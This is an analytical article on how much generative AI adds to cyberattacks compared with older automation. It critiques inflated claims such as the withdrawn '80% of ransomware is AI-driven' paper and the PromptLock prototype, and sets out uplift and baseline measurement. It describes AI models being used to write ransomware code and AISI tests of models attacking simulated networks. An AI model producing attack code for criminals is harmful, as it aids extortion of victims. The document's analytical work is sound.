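# How much AI adds to cyberattacks beyond older automation

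## What was already automated before generative AI?

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computers, knock them offline, or use them to rob or deceive the people who depend on them. Attackers have long used software to automate tedious work. In 1989, a researcher named Meyer found programs for this on hackers' bulletin boards, according to *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020). By November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a criminal could download or rent nearly every component of an ordinary attack.

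Companies, police forces and journalists now describe some attacks as "AI-enabled". The label fits any attack in which the attacker used AI at any stage, even if the AI made no difference. Uplift is the difference AI makes to an attacker's success, speed, cost or scale. It is measured against a counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened if the attacker had lacked the AI but kept every other available tool. In 2022 those other tools already automated much of the work, so a baseline that assumes an attacker typing commands by hand is too low.

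### Three things people call AI

The oldest kind of automation is fixed automation, in which a script, or short program, carries out set steps without judgment. For example, a script can try a password, check the reply and try the next one. Such programs can be very fast, and their output can look varied. Spammers, for instance, use programs that swap the greeting, the name and a few phrases in a template. Defenders can search for the template because it stays the same from message to message.

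Older machine learning uses models trained on examples to sort or score things, such as separating spam from ordinary mail. Defenders have relied on it for years, and attackers have used it for narrow jobs like reading the distorted letters in CAPTCHA tests.

Generative AI produces new text, code, images or sound on request. Developers can also turn a generative model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, so that it takes actions in sequence and reacts to the results. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, points out that generated text varies far more than text from a template, so filters that look for known patterns work less well against it. Generative models existed before ChatGPT but were mostly used by researchers and developers, so ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a reasonable dividing line between older automation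 and generative AI.

### One ordinary attack, from target to payment

Suppose that in early 2022 a criminal plans to extort money from a mid-sized company using ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with the National Crime Agency, is probably the best public description of how this business works. It came out ten months after ChatGPT, but much of what it describes is older.

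An attack begins with a search, usually one that isn't aimed at any particular company. In mass scanning, software sends a short probe to a huge number of internet addresses and records which machines answer. The free scanner ZMap, which researchers released in 2013, made it far easier to cover all of IPv4, the numbering scheme that gives the internet about 4.3 billion addresses. On a one-gigabit connection, ZMap can send almost 1.5 million probes a second and scan the whole range in under an hour. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) attributed 35 percent of the scanning packets observed in early 2024 to ZMap, though it could be identified only in TCP traffic, which made up the great majority of the total. Most ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers, with attackers among the other users, so the number of scans is a poor measure of the number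 of attacks.

Next the criminal needs a way in. One option is a known flaw that the company has not yet patched. The NCSC reports that working code for exploiting a flaw is, in most cases, widely available on criminal forums within a week of the patch's release. Another option is to guess a password, using free programs such as Hydra that try common passwords on a login page until one works.

Credential stuffing improves on guessing passwords because people reuse them. A script takes usernames and passwords leaked from one website and tries them on many others. *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?* (Li, Ranieri and colleagues, 2017) counted 1.9 billion leaked logins that criminals were trading on underground forums between March 2016 and March 2017.

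The same researchers found 12.4 million potential victims of phishing kits. A phishing kit is a ready-made package of a fake login page and the code that sends whatever the victim types to the attacker. The buyer puts it on a server and sends out links. According to Tom's Hardware, in *Google: Data Breaches Account For Most Stolen Credentials*, the study identified 4,069 distinct kits. The most popular one imitated the Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail login pages, was used by 2,599 criminals and collected over 1.4 million credentials. Kit makers were under little pressure to invent anything better, and Collier and Clayton (2022) remark in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, a paper from five months before ChatGPT, that such kits had barely changed in 15 years.

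Criminals can also buy access instead of doing this work themselves. Stolen credentials for most services typically cost under $100, according to the NCSC. An "initial access broker" sells entry to a company's network for some thousands of dollars, after checking that the login works, estimating the number of machines and looking up what the business is worth.

Once inside, the attacker has to gain wider permissions, find the valuable data and reach the backups. Exploit frameworks such as Metasploit, public since 2003, help by providing many ready-made exploits through one set of commands, along with tools for controlling a machine after an exploit has worked. Users can select exploits that earlier attackers would have had to code themselves. Criminals also use Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for security teams that simulate attacks on their employers or clients. It is hard to ban because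 its legitimate customers need it.

Most of the human judgment remained at this stage. A framework runs the command it gets, but somebody has to read the output and choose the next command. Collier and Clayton describe even skilled intruders as working from a playlist of known exploits, though they acknowledge that combining these can take creativity and considerable experience. Ransomware suppliers also value this skill, which is partly why they let the people who carry out the intrusion keep the larger share of the ransom.

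Some suppliers sell ransomware as a service. The customer, or "affiliate", logs in to a web portal, sets options and receives a fresh copy of the ransomware with its own encryption keys. Many suppliers also provide a channel for negotiating with the victim and a website for publishing stolen files if the victim refuses to pay. Affiliates could also buy the software outright, and one seller offered the source code of a strain called Dharma for as little as $2,000. Lawfare reported in *International Law Enforcement Takedown of NetWalker and Emotet* that in January 2021 US prosecutors unsealed charges against one affiliate of the NetWalker service who had allegedly obtained at least $27.6 million.

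Criminals can also use services to collect the money. Victims pay in cryptocurrency, and "tumbling" services split each payment into small transactions and pass them through several exchanges to make it harder for investigators to trace. Some exchanges knowingly help turn the proceeds into ordinary currency.

Security analysts have standard names for most of these steps. ATT&CK, a public catalog maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, lists methods that attackers have been seen to use. Each entry is called a "technique," and there are entries for scanning, credential stuffing and encrypting data for ransom. Most entries describe what the attacker did without specifying how. Credential stuffing is therefore the same technique whether the intruder uses a ten-line script or asks an AI agent to do it. Analysts can use the catalog to compare old attacks with new ones, but it isn't enough on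 its own to show that AI mattered.

### Mirai and Emotet

Two botnets from before 2022 show the scale that fixed automation could reach. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that one operator controls remotely.

The Mirai botnet consisted mostly of home routers and cameras. Its program scanned the internet at random for devices that accepted remote logins and tried a fixed list of 64 factory-set username and password combinations. Each device it captured then joined the scanning. Bursztein reconstructs the botnet's growth in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* from measurements he and his colleagues made. The infection started from a single address on August 1, 2016, and doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours. The botnet held 65,000 devices by the end of the first day and more than 600,000 at its peak that November.

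Mirai's operators used the botnet for denial-of-service attacks, floods of traffic that leave a website unable to answer real visitors. One flood, against the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs, reached 623 gigabits per second, compared with around 400 for the largest previous attack on public record. Another used 145,000 devices against the hosting company OVH. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) reports that one of Mirai's creators admitted to a friend that a customer who had rented part of the botnet paid for that attack. Mirai's author then posted the source code on a hacking forum. Bursztein and his colleagues later found 33 separate clusters of control servers, evidence that several groups were running their own copies. One copycat confessed to taking $10,000 from a Liberian internet provider to knock out its competitors.

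This earlier automation didn't take much cleverness. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) concluded that "novice malicious techniques" could capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet.

Emotet first appeared in 2014 as malware for stealing bank logins. It grew into a delivery service whose operators infected computers and hired out the access to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes a fully automated process for delivering the malware by email. The lures changed with the season and the news, from invoices and shipping notices to information about COVID-19. The malware was also polymorphic: its code changed each time it ran, so antivirus programs that searched for known code could miss it. By 2020, Emotet's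 operators already had both topical emails and self-changing malware, which might now be taken for the work of a language model.

Police found the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected with Emotet between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Addresses give only a rough count of computers, since many connections change theirs. The Justice Department put the worldwide cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2017, an infection left one North Carolina school district without its network for two weeks and cost it more than $1.4 million.

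Fraudsters had comparable infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Justice says the 911 S5 botnet took in over 19 million internet addresses and enabled billions of dollars of pandemic and unemployment fraud. Propagandists used social media bots, which are accounts that software runs in bulk. Hughes and colleagues count these bots among the areas that were highly automated before generative AI.

### How attackers became customers

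The people committing these crimes changed along with the tools. According to Hughes and colleagues, a small population of fairly skilled enthusiasts in the 1980s built their own programs and broke into corporate and government networks. In the 1990s, larger communities formed around them, full of beginners ("script kiddies", or "skids") who ran other people's tools with little idea of how they worked. The tools were awkward to use, so sellers began helping buyers configure them. Sellers then started keeping the tools and charging for their use, with support included. This developed into cybercrime-as-a-service, the market in which specialists rent out attack tools, access and support.

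Sometimes an accident pushed sellers into renting out their tools. After the source code of Zeus, a widely sold piece of crimeware, leaked, sellers could no longer make money from copies and began renting out "Zeus-as-a-service" instead. Collier and colleagues argue that truly large-scale crime has generally come only with this kind of shared, rented infrastructure, whose users "require no technical skill whatsoever". In a later post on Light Blue Touchpaper, *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the Cambridge researchers say that renting let the skill barrier fall "to near zero".

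Collier and Clayton describe a case from Lincolnshire, in England. In April 2020 a 17-year-old set up a copy of a gift voucher company's website and bought Google adverts so that it appeared above the real one. He took £6,000 in a week. When police arrested him, they found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer and 197 PayPal accounts that had received a total of £323,000. Copying a website is easy, and ordinary shops buy adverts too. Collier and Clayton call people like him entrepreneurs. They make up the vast majority of those who do direct, serious harm, and they seldom have any real knowledge of the technology.

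Much of this evidence comes from an overlapping group of researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, who study forums, chat channels and the people who run rented services. The NCSC, a government agency, reaches much the same view of ransomware. It says most incidents result from problems such as weak passwords and missing patches, and that rented software handles much of the difficult work. But the finding is about common, high-volume crime. It does not apply to state intelligence services, or to operations like the SolarWinds intrusion, which Collier and Clayton themselves call sophisticated. In that intrusion, attackers forged the digital certificates that thousands of organizations relied on to decide who could log in.

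Low-skill cybercrime still took a lot of work. Someone had to keep the rented servers running, answer customers' complaints, move money between accounts and talk frightened victims through buying cryptocurrency. Collier and colleagues found that this work was so tedious that people burned out and shut their services down. Hughes and colleagues identify the failure to automate such chores as a main obstacle to growth for many criminal businesses. If generative AI adds much to common cybercrime, it may well do so in this office work, or inside a victim's network, where somebody still had to choose the next command, rather than in scanning the internet or trying stolen passwords, which were already cheap and fast.

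## How do reports credit AI with older methods?

By 2022, scripts, botnets and rented ransomware already automated much of an attack, so a report on AI-enabled attacks can easily credit AI with what these older tools did. Some authors call any automation AI. Others list a criminal group as an AI user without evidence, or assume that AI caused the harm in every attack that involved it. Security companies and journalists have also presented a laboratory prototype as a live threat, and headline writers have claimed much more than the research showed. One 2025 working paper makes several of these mistakes.

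### The 80 percent paper

In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, finished *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and reported that 80.83 percent of those recorded in 2024 were "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI".

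A "threat actor" is the group behind an attack, so this is a count of attacks by groups that the authors believed to use AI. All 815 of the LockBit gang's incidents count toward the 80.83 percent, whether or not anyone used AI in them. The paper's executive summary makes a stronger claim, that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

A count like this depends on knowing which groups use AI, and the paper never explains how that was decided. It does cite a source beside the name of each of the eight groups that make up the 80.83 percent. The table lists those sources and also includes two gangs that appear only in a later table of the paper.

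| Group | Incidents in 2024 | Source cited beside the name |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page forecasting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on one attack |
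| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's research on the group's alleged use of AI |
| Play | 340 | None (outside the 80.83 percent) |
| Medusa | 199 | None (outside the 80.83 percent) |

The government advisories come from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks ransomware groups, objected that "CISA never said AI anywhere", as quoted in *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper*, a post on the blog Pivot to AI. The four gangs with CISA advisories account for 1,707 of the 2,272 supposedly AI-enabled incidents. If Beaumont is right, the evidence for three quarters of those incidents comes from documents that don't mention AI. FunkSec is the only group whose source, judging by its title, is about AI use that had already happened, and its 74 incidents are under 3 percent of the 2024 total.

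The denominator is also a problem, because it apparently includes only ten gangs' attacks. Siegel and colleagues give 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware events, but the 2024 column of their later table of the "top 10" AI-associated gangs also adds up to exactly 2,811. If so, the 80.83 percent is the share of eight gangs among those ten, and by the paper's own labels it should have been 100 percent. The figure therefore could not estimate AI's share of all ransomware even if every label were correct. The same table also gives little support to the "dramatic surge" in attacks that they describe, since the ten gangs' combined total rose only about 2 percent, from 2,751 in 2023 to 2,811 in 2024.

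The paper also treats ordinary automation as AI. It cites WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". Both were worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine by following fixed instructions, much as Mirai did. It also describes Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected devices, as using AI. According to the paper, LockBit's software uses AI models to pick the best moment to encrypt a victim's files, often at night, on weekends or during holidays, but a criminal could choose those times with a calendar.

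The paper includes Emotet, the botnet that police disrupted in January 2021, in its list of what AI-powered ransomware can do. Beaumont mocked the authors for describing it as "AI driven", though their wording, "AI-like features", is a little softer. Those features are guessing weak passwords and searching for badly configured machines, and Mirai's operators needed only a fixed list to guess passwords.

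Each retelling made the claim stronger. An MIT Sloan blog post was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on the trade site SecureWorld, that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that criminals were deploying AI agents to run whole campaigns.

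The criticism came that autumn. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes Beaumont calling the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and saying that its claim about the gangs was untrue, based on his own monitoring of many of them. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, said he had burst out laughing at the title and laughed even harder at the methods. He objected that the paper counted any group that used AI in any capacity, without explaining how that use was established.

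MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said that he and his colleagues were working on a new version as fast as possible. He said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. That position is reasonable but far weaker than the paper's title, and Siegel concedes by it that the measuring is still to be done. No revised version seems to have appeared since.

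### When attackers really did use AI

Even when an attacker certainly used AI, a report can be wrong to assume that AI changed the outcome. IBM (2026) announced in July that one in four malicious data breaches were AI-enabled, a 56 percent increase over the previous year, and that these cost companies $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. AI did not necessarily cause the difference of about $1 million.

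To support that reading, IBM would have to compare AI-enabled breaches with similar breaches at similar companies by criminals who lacked AI. It compared them with the global average instead, so the choice of targets could explain a good part of the gap. According to IBM Japan's *「2026年データ侵害のコストに関する調査レポート」日本語版を公開* (2026), the Japanese announcement of the same study, 62 percent of the AI-driven attacks were on critical infrastructure, concentrated in finance and energy. The average breach cost $6.3 million in finance and $5.2 million in energy.

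As a rough check, suppose the 62 percent split evenly between those two industries and each of these breaches cost its industry's average, while the remaining attacks cost the global average. AI-enabled breaches would then average about $5.5 million, so the mix of industries alone would explain nearly half of the gap. This is only an illustration, because the industry averages already include some AI-enabled breaches. Better-organized criminals may also have adopted AI sooner, and their attacks would probably have been expensive without it. IBM Japan instead presents the high costs in finance and energy as a result of AI attacks concentrating there.

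A smaller slip of the same kind appears in Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), an article about figures from the insurance broker Marsh. The headline uses the careful word "coincide", but the accompanying summary says AI is speeding up cyberattacks and "leading to more incidents reported by businesses".

### "AI-related" breaches at Reuters

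The annual Data Breach Investigations Report from the American telecommunications company Verizon draws on cases from police forces, investigators and insurers. In the 2026 edition, 31 percent of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives the previous year's figure as 20 percent. Stolen credentials, usually the most common starting point, fell to 13 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

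Verizon found that the exploitation of software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials. Its 31 percent figure for exploitation covers flaws of every kind, no matter who found them or how, so it would include an intruder who ran a ten-year-old exploit from Metasploit. But Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (May 19, 2026) opened with the claim that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials.

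The confusion probably began with Verizon's own announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (Verizon, 2026). Its first key finding is that nearly a third of breaches start with the exploitation of vulnerabilities "in an AI world". A few lines earlier, it says the change has come while "AI-detected vulnerabilities are in the news". A reporter could easily combine these two statements. The Reuters headline leaves out Verizon's judgment that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", but the story includes it.

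Other outlets made much the same mistake. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* is headlined "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches", and ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, used a similar headline for *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

Verizon's analysts had a more ordinary explanation, that companies were falling behind on patches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog of those known to be exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* adds that organizations had 50 percent more critical flaws to patch. A new category called "pretexting", for attackers who invent a story to win a victim's trust, also lowered the share for stolen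 credentials by a couple of percentage points, but not enough to change the ranking.

AI may still have contributed. Verizon states that attackers use it to cut the time needed to exploit a known flaw "from months to mere hours". But months seems a slow baseline, since the NCSC reported in 2023 that working exploits usually appeared within a week of a patch. Neither Reuters nor Verizon's announcement gives a figure for how many of the breaches in the 31 percent involved AI, which would be needed to support a headline about AI-related breaches.

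### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Two of its researchers, Anton Cherepanov and Peter Strýček, had come across samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check.

PromptLock carried written instructions for a language model instead of the finished code that ordinary ransomware carries. According to SecurityWeek, it used gpt-oss:20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to write small programs on the spot that listed the victim's files, inspected them and copied out selected data. Because the model wrote new code each time, PromptLock was polymorphic, as Emotet had been.

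NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that ESET learned two days after the announcement that the program was a research prototype from New York University's engineering school. Doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues had built it to demonstrate that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work. The program did not function outside the laboratory.

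Accounts differ on how badly ESET misjudged PromptLock. iTnews reports that the company mistook the files for working ransomware made by criminals. But according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), the ESET researchers wrote from the start that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that it looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. By the second account, much of the exaggeration seems to have come later. TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted*, for instance, mentions the proof of concept in the text, but the headline continues "and here's why we should all be worried". ESET posted a clarification on X, which The Hacker News (2025) added to its article.

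PromptLock still showed that the method could work in a laboratory in 2025, which matters for forecasting, but it had no victims and should not be counted as an attack. Criminals were, however, already using AI to make ransomware by then. Infosecurity Magazine's correction about PromptLock directly follows its account of a criminal who had used Anthropic's model Claude to develop, refine and distribute several ransomware variants.

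### Who gains from a larger number

Such errors can accumulate without anyone lying, because most people who publish figures on AI attacks have some reason to prefer a large one. Safe Security, for example, sells a product built on AI agents. *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* accuses the company of advertising that product as developed with MIT and of citing the 80 percent paper as proof that customers need it. The paper's title page disclosed that two of its authors worked for Safe Security. However, the paper also recommends using AI to measure a company's cyber risk, and its source for this is a Safe Security web page on how the firm's own product is "transforming" the field.

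Larger companies have similar interests. IBM sells security tools that use AI and automation. In the same announcement as the $6 million figure, IBM Japan reports that businesses using such tools throughout their security work cut the cost of a breach by about $2 million on average. Verizon attributed its 31 percent figure to slow patching, but Fortra, another security vendor, named AI as the likely reason. Vendors' figures still deserve attention because vendors have much of the data on real intrusions, but it makes sense to check what a figure measures before repeating it.

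Researchers want attention for their work too. NYU's engineering school titled the page about its own harmless prototype *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization*. Companies that develop AI models also have an incentive to exaggerate, but it is probably weaker than it is for a firm selling protection. Anthropic, for example, supplied part of the AI analysis in Verizon's report (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). Publishing such work lets a company advertise how capable its models are and how closely it watches for abuse, but it also obliges the company to admit that criminals used its product.

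The press can get two stories from an alarming claim, first by reporting it and then by reporting its collapse. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that one TechRadar writer covered the MIT paper under the claim that "only 20% of ransomware is not powered by A.I." and then covered the backlash. In the second article, the writer noted that "several outlets" had cited the paper but didn't mention that TechRadar was one of them, and added no correction to the first article.

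Specialists disagree about how much AI has changed cybersecurity. In *Weekly Update 525* (October 2026), Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned, complained about people hyping AI as a "data breach monster" when the evidence to date was "quite the opposite". But the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, calls AI "a turning point for cybersecurity".

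### Why reports can also miss AI

Reports can also give AI too little credit, because an attack that involved AI often looks just like one that didn't. Beaumont's best argument against the MIT paper has this weakness. In a passage that Pixel Envy quotes, he writes that any serious company that investigates break-ins will name the same classic causes, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices. Those investigators see real cases every day, so their experience is good evidence that criminals have not needed new ways to break in.

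Incident records are weak evidence about whether criminals use AI. If a language model wrote the email that tricked an employee out of a password, or helped write the exploit for an unpatched device, the investigator would still record a stolen password or an unpatched device. Investigators are even less likely to notice AI in the routine work of a criminal business, such as answering customers or translating messages to victims, because that work leaves little trace on the victim's network.

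Beaumont went further and wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". That was too strong even in late 2025, because a criminal had already used Claude to develop several ransomware variants.

*Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that, in Verizon's collaboration with Anthropic, the median technique for which attackers sought AI's help already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware. An analyst who found one of these techniques on a company's network would usually have no particular reason to suspect AI.

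PromptLock was easy to identify because ESET's researchers could read its instructions to the model inside the file. A criminal who gets code from a chatbot and packages it as malware leaves no such instructions behind. So analysts can most confidently call malware AI-powered when it uses a model while it runs, and they will miss most cases in which a model only helped write the code.

AI companies can see what users ask their models only on their own services. PromptLock ran its model locally, as Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* explains, so its requests never reached OpenAI's servers. The company that built a model can't see criminals who use it this way. Criminals who use a hosted service appear in its abuse records only if the company catches them, and they have good reason to disguise what they are doing.

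For most incidents, then, the accurate answer to "did the attacker use AI?" is "unknown". Siegel and colleagues in effect answered "yes" for whole gangs. An analyst who answers "no" wherever there is no visible sign of AI will undercount its use, and nobody can tell by how much from the incident records alone.

Annual reports also lag behind events. The cases in Verizon's 2026 edition occurred between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for software flaws, as Help Net Security notes. They also predate Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model announced in April 2026 whose ability to find and exploit flaws caused wide concern. Verizon warned that its assessment of AI's limited effect might already be out of date.

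## What should an AI-assisted attack be compared with?

IBM compared AI-enabled breaches with the average breach, and Verizon compared attackers who exploit a flaw within hours with attackers who need months. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because neither uses a counterfactual baseline, which is the attack the same criminal would have made without AI. That attack never took place, so the analyst has to work out what it would have looked like. The same campaign can show a large effect or none, depending on which tools the analyst assumes the attacker would have used instead.

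### An invented phishing campaign

Suppose a criminal rents a phishing kit and uses it to send 100,000 messages, and 100 people enter their passwords. The criminal then has a language model rewrite the messages and sends another 100,000 to similar people. This time, 150 people enter their passwords.

A report that counts the victims of AI-enabled attacks would count 150. But the kit without AI would have caught about 100 people, so the uplift from AI is about 50 victims.

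Let p1 be the attacker's success rate with AI and p0 the same attacker's success rate without it. Here p1 is 150 in 100,000, or 0.15 percent, and p0 is 0.10 percent.

- Uplift = p1 − p0 = 0.05 percentage points, or 50 extra victims per 100,000 messages.
- Attributable fraction = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 0.05 / 0.15 = one third.

The attributable fraction measures what share of the harm from AI-assisted attacks would not have occurred without the AI. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking.

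It helps to report the amount of harm attributable to AI as well as the fraction, because the fraction alone doesn't show how large the problem is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with heart attacks and shark attacks: a 5 percent rise in deaths from the former is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from the latter. Likewise, an attributable fraction of one third means one person in a scam with three victims, while a fraction of 1 percent means 10,000 people in a scam with a million victims.

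Success rates also don't capture changes in the number of attacks. Suppose the AI doesn't make the messages more convincing but saves enough time for the criminal to send 200,000 of them instead of 100,000. The success rate stays at 0.10 percent, so the formula gives an attributable fraction of zero, even though there are now 200 victims instead of 100. Using the total number of victims over a given period instead of the rates gives (200 − 100) / 200, or one half. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls a higher chance that an attack succeeds "efficacy uplift" and a larger number of attacks "volume uplift". It also defines "target uplift", the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims.

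Uplift can also be negative. If spam filters caught the model's messages more often than the kit's, and only 80 people fell for them, the uplift would be −20. But many people use the word only for improvements, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organizations' definitions contradict one another. The research institute RAND, for instance, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and then only for a change in performance from one version of a model to the next. To interpret "uplift" in a company's report, a reader needs to know what the company compared.

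### Why nobody can observe p0

The criminal who sent AI-written messages did not also send the old ones to the same people at the same moment. A victim who typed in a password after reading the AI's message might also have fallen for the kit's template, and server logs can't show whether they would have. So nobody can observe p0 for a single attack or pick out the 50 extra victims from among the 150.

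The figure of 50 is also a net one. The AI version might have fooled 60 people who would have deleted the clumsier original and failed to fool 10 who would have trusted it. In that case, the AI would have changed the outcome for 70 people.

Analysts therefore estimate p0 from other attacks. They can randomly assign people to work with or without AI, or compare AI users with similar attackers who don't use it, or use attacks from before AI was available. Comparing users with non-users overstates AI's effect if the better criminals adopted AI first. Older attacks are a poor baseline if defenses have changed since. Suppose the kit's success rate of 0.10 percent dates from 2021, and better email filters mean the same kit would now catch only 50 people per 100,000 messages. The true uplift is then 100 victims, and an analyst who relies on the old figure would miss half of it.

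### Six possible baselines

Even with perfect data, the analyst would still have to decide what "without AI" means. The table lists six common choices.

| What the attacker has instead of the AI | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| No tools | How much the AI can do, but little about how much harm it adds |
| Web search | Whether the AI supplies knowledge that a beginner couldn't easily look up |
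| The best existing kit or scanner | Whether the AI improves on automation that criminals can already get |
| A hired expert | Whether the AI can replace scarce skill, and how much money it saves |
| An older AI model | What the newest model adds to its predecessors |
| A freely downloadable model | What a company could prevent by restricting its own model |

Almost any tool looks dangerous when compared with using no tools. Someone writing phishing emails by hand might manage 200 in the time the campaign takes. At a success rate of 0.10 percent, those emails would probably fool nobody, so nearly all of the 150 victims would be attributed to the AI.

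Web search is a sensible baseline for tests of knowledge. Amazon's safety policy, for example, bases its threshold for cyberattacks on whether a model gives "material uplift" over public research or existing tools "such as internet search". But web search is too low a baseline for most cybercrime, because attackers can also download working software. An AI that explains how to scan the internet adds little for someone who can install a scanner like ZMap.

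For common crime, the right baseline is usually the best existing kit or scanner that the particular attacker could have obtained. The Lincolnshire teenager with the fake voucher site could surely have rented a phishing kit, but he had no access to an intelligence service's tools.

The result is quite different if the AI is compared with a hired expert. Suppose a skilled con artist could have written messages that also caught 150 people, for a fee of $3,000, and that the AI costs $30. Against this baseline the AI adds no victims, so the attributable fraction is zero and the only uplift is the $2,970 that the criminal saves.

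This is the right baseline only if the criminal would have hired the expert. If each victim brings in $100, the 50 extra victims are worth $5,000, which is more than the expert's fee, so the criminal would have paid it and AI only raises the profits. But if each victim brings in $20, the extra victims are worth only $1,000 and hiring the expert would lose money. Without AI, the criminal would then have sent the kit's ordinary template and caught 100 people, so the attributable fraction is again one third. The baseline should therefore be something the attacker could have afforded and would have chosen, and the fact that an expert could do the same work doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

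An older model is a useful baseline for a company about to release a new one, but comparing attacks against it doesn't measure the effect of AI as a whole. A freely downloadable model is also a useful baseline for the company, because if criminals can get nearly the same help from a model on their own computers, blocking them from the company's service prevents less harm than it might appear to.

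In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones at hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best downloadable model it tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. One long attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which got equally far.

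These simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of the gap between models than of whether an attack on a real company would succeed. AISI also warns that downloadable models may not repeat the sudden improvement it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. A downloadable model might therefore be a poor substitute for some time for a criminal who wants the abilities of those two.

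### The marginal-risk framework

The best-known method for making such comparisons comes from a debate over whether developers should let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. People had warned that criminals would use models released this way, called open models, for scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed that researchers estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search.

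They adapted their method from threat modeling, a standard exercise in computer security, and illustrated it with software that searches for security flaws. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. For the search for flaws, these range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had Metasploit, as well as "fuzzers", programs that feed odd inputs to other software until something breaks. They also had a natural advantage, since one working flaw is enough for an attacker while a defender has to deal with all of them.
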